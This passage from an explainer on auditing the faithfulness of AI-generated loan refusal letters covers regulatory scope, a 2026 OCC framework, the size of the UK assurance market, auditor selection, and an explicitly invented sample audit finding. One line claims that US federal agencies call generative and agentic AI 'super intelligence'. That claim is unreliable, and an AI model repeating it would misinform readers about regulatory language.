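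The exclusions could leave a whole lending system outside the guidance. Suppose a language model reads the applicant's documents and a simple program then applies a fixed rule. The language model is out of scope because it is generative. The program is also out of scope if no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies its rule. But if the bank derived the rule from past borrowers' records, the program probably counts as a model.

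In November 2026 the OCC issued a separate framework that covers generative and agentic AI, which US federal agencies now call "super intelligence". According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the framework's illustrative scoring method assesses whether someone can trace an output to a rationale good enough for legal duties such as refusal notices. It puts real-time credit decisions in the most critical of four tiers. The traceability test is closer to what an auditor of refusal letters needs, but a traceable rationale could still be false. The framework is a resource for the OCC's examiners and creates no new duties for banks.

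### Finding someone to do the work

An audit like this needs someone who understands models, sampling and credit law, and such people may be hard to find. *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, counted over 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, but independent third-party firms made up a relatively small part of it. The market was worth about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, and the roadmap estimated that this could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if the UK removes barriers to AI adoption.

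These figures are for companies, not qualified auditors, and a firm that advises on AI policy may never have tested an explanation. The government that published the roadmap left office in 2026, so its plans may no longer be policy. Verma and colleagues add that AI auditing lacks the standard tools, metrics and expertise that financial auditing has.

A bank therefore can't rely on a job title when choosing an auditor. It could first ask candidates to find the false letters in a mixed batch. An auditor who won't say what failure rate their sample could rule out would also be a poor choice.

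### A sample finding for the loan model

The report has to list the changes that would invalidate its conclusion, some of which are easy to overlook. For example, if the bank raises its cut-off from 40 to 55 percent without changing the model, the applicant with all three adverse features still has a risk of 70 percent and is refused. But clearing the short credit history alone would now lower the risk to 50 percent and get them the loan, while clearing missed payments or high debt alone would not. The letter that was correct before is now false, and the one that gives a short credit history as the reason is true.

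Language models need retesting even more often. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports the OCC's view that a single validation may not be enough when a system's outputs vary or its behaviour changes with model updates, prompts or third-party changes.

This invented finding is for the original loan model, with the cut-off at 40 percent.

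| Part | Finding |
|---|---|
| Claim 1 | Clearing the features named in a refusal letter, with everything else unchanged, would have led to an approval. Clearing any other set of the same size or smaller would not. |
| Claim 2 | At least 80 percent of readers can tell which changes would get them the loan. |
| Scope | Model version 4, with a cut-off of 40 percent. All 5,200 refusals from July to September 2026 that no employee reviewed. |
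| Access | Live queries with risk scores, the list of model inputs and the decision log. No training data. |
| Pass marks, set before testing | For claim 1, a failure rate below 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. For claim 2, at least 80 percent correct answers. |
| Tests | The auditor drew 300 refusals at random from the log, rescored them, and resubmitted each with every possible set of features cleared. They also tested 20 false letters planted by a colleague. A panel of 355 people resembling the bank's applicants each read a letter and answered one question. |
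| Results | None of the 300 letters failed. All 300 scores matched the log, and the test caught all 20 planted letters. Of the readers, 70 percent answered correctly (95 percent confidence interval: 65 to 75). |
| Conclusion | The evidence supports claim 1 and contradicts claim 2. The letters are faithful, but the bank should rewrite them and test them with readers again. |
| Limits | Only six letters went to recent immigrants, too few for a conclusion about that group. Without the training data, the auditor could not refit the model on shuffled outcomes. The finding does not cover whether the refusals were fair or the predictions accurate. It is not a legal opinion: the bank's lawyers chose a reading of "principal reason" under which the letters never mention credit history. |
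| Retest if | The bank refits or replaces the model, changes the cut-off, adds an input, switches data supplier, changes the letter or the software that writes it, or offers the loan to a new kind of applicant. Also retest if a complaint turns up a false letter, and by 30 September 2027 in any case. |
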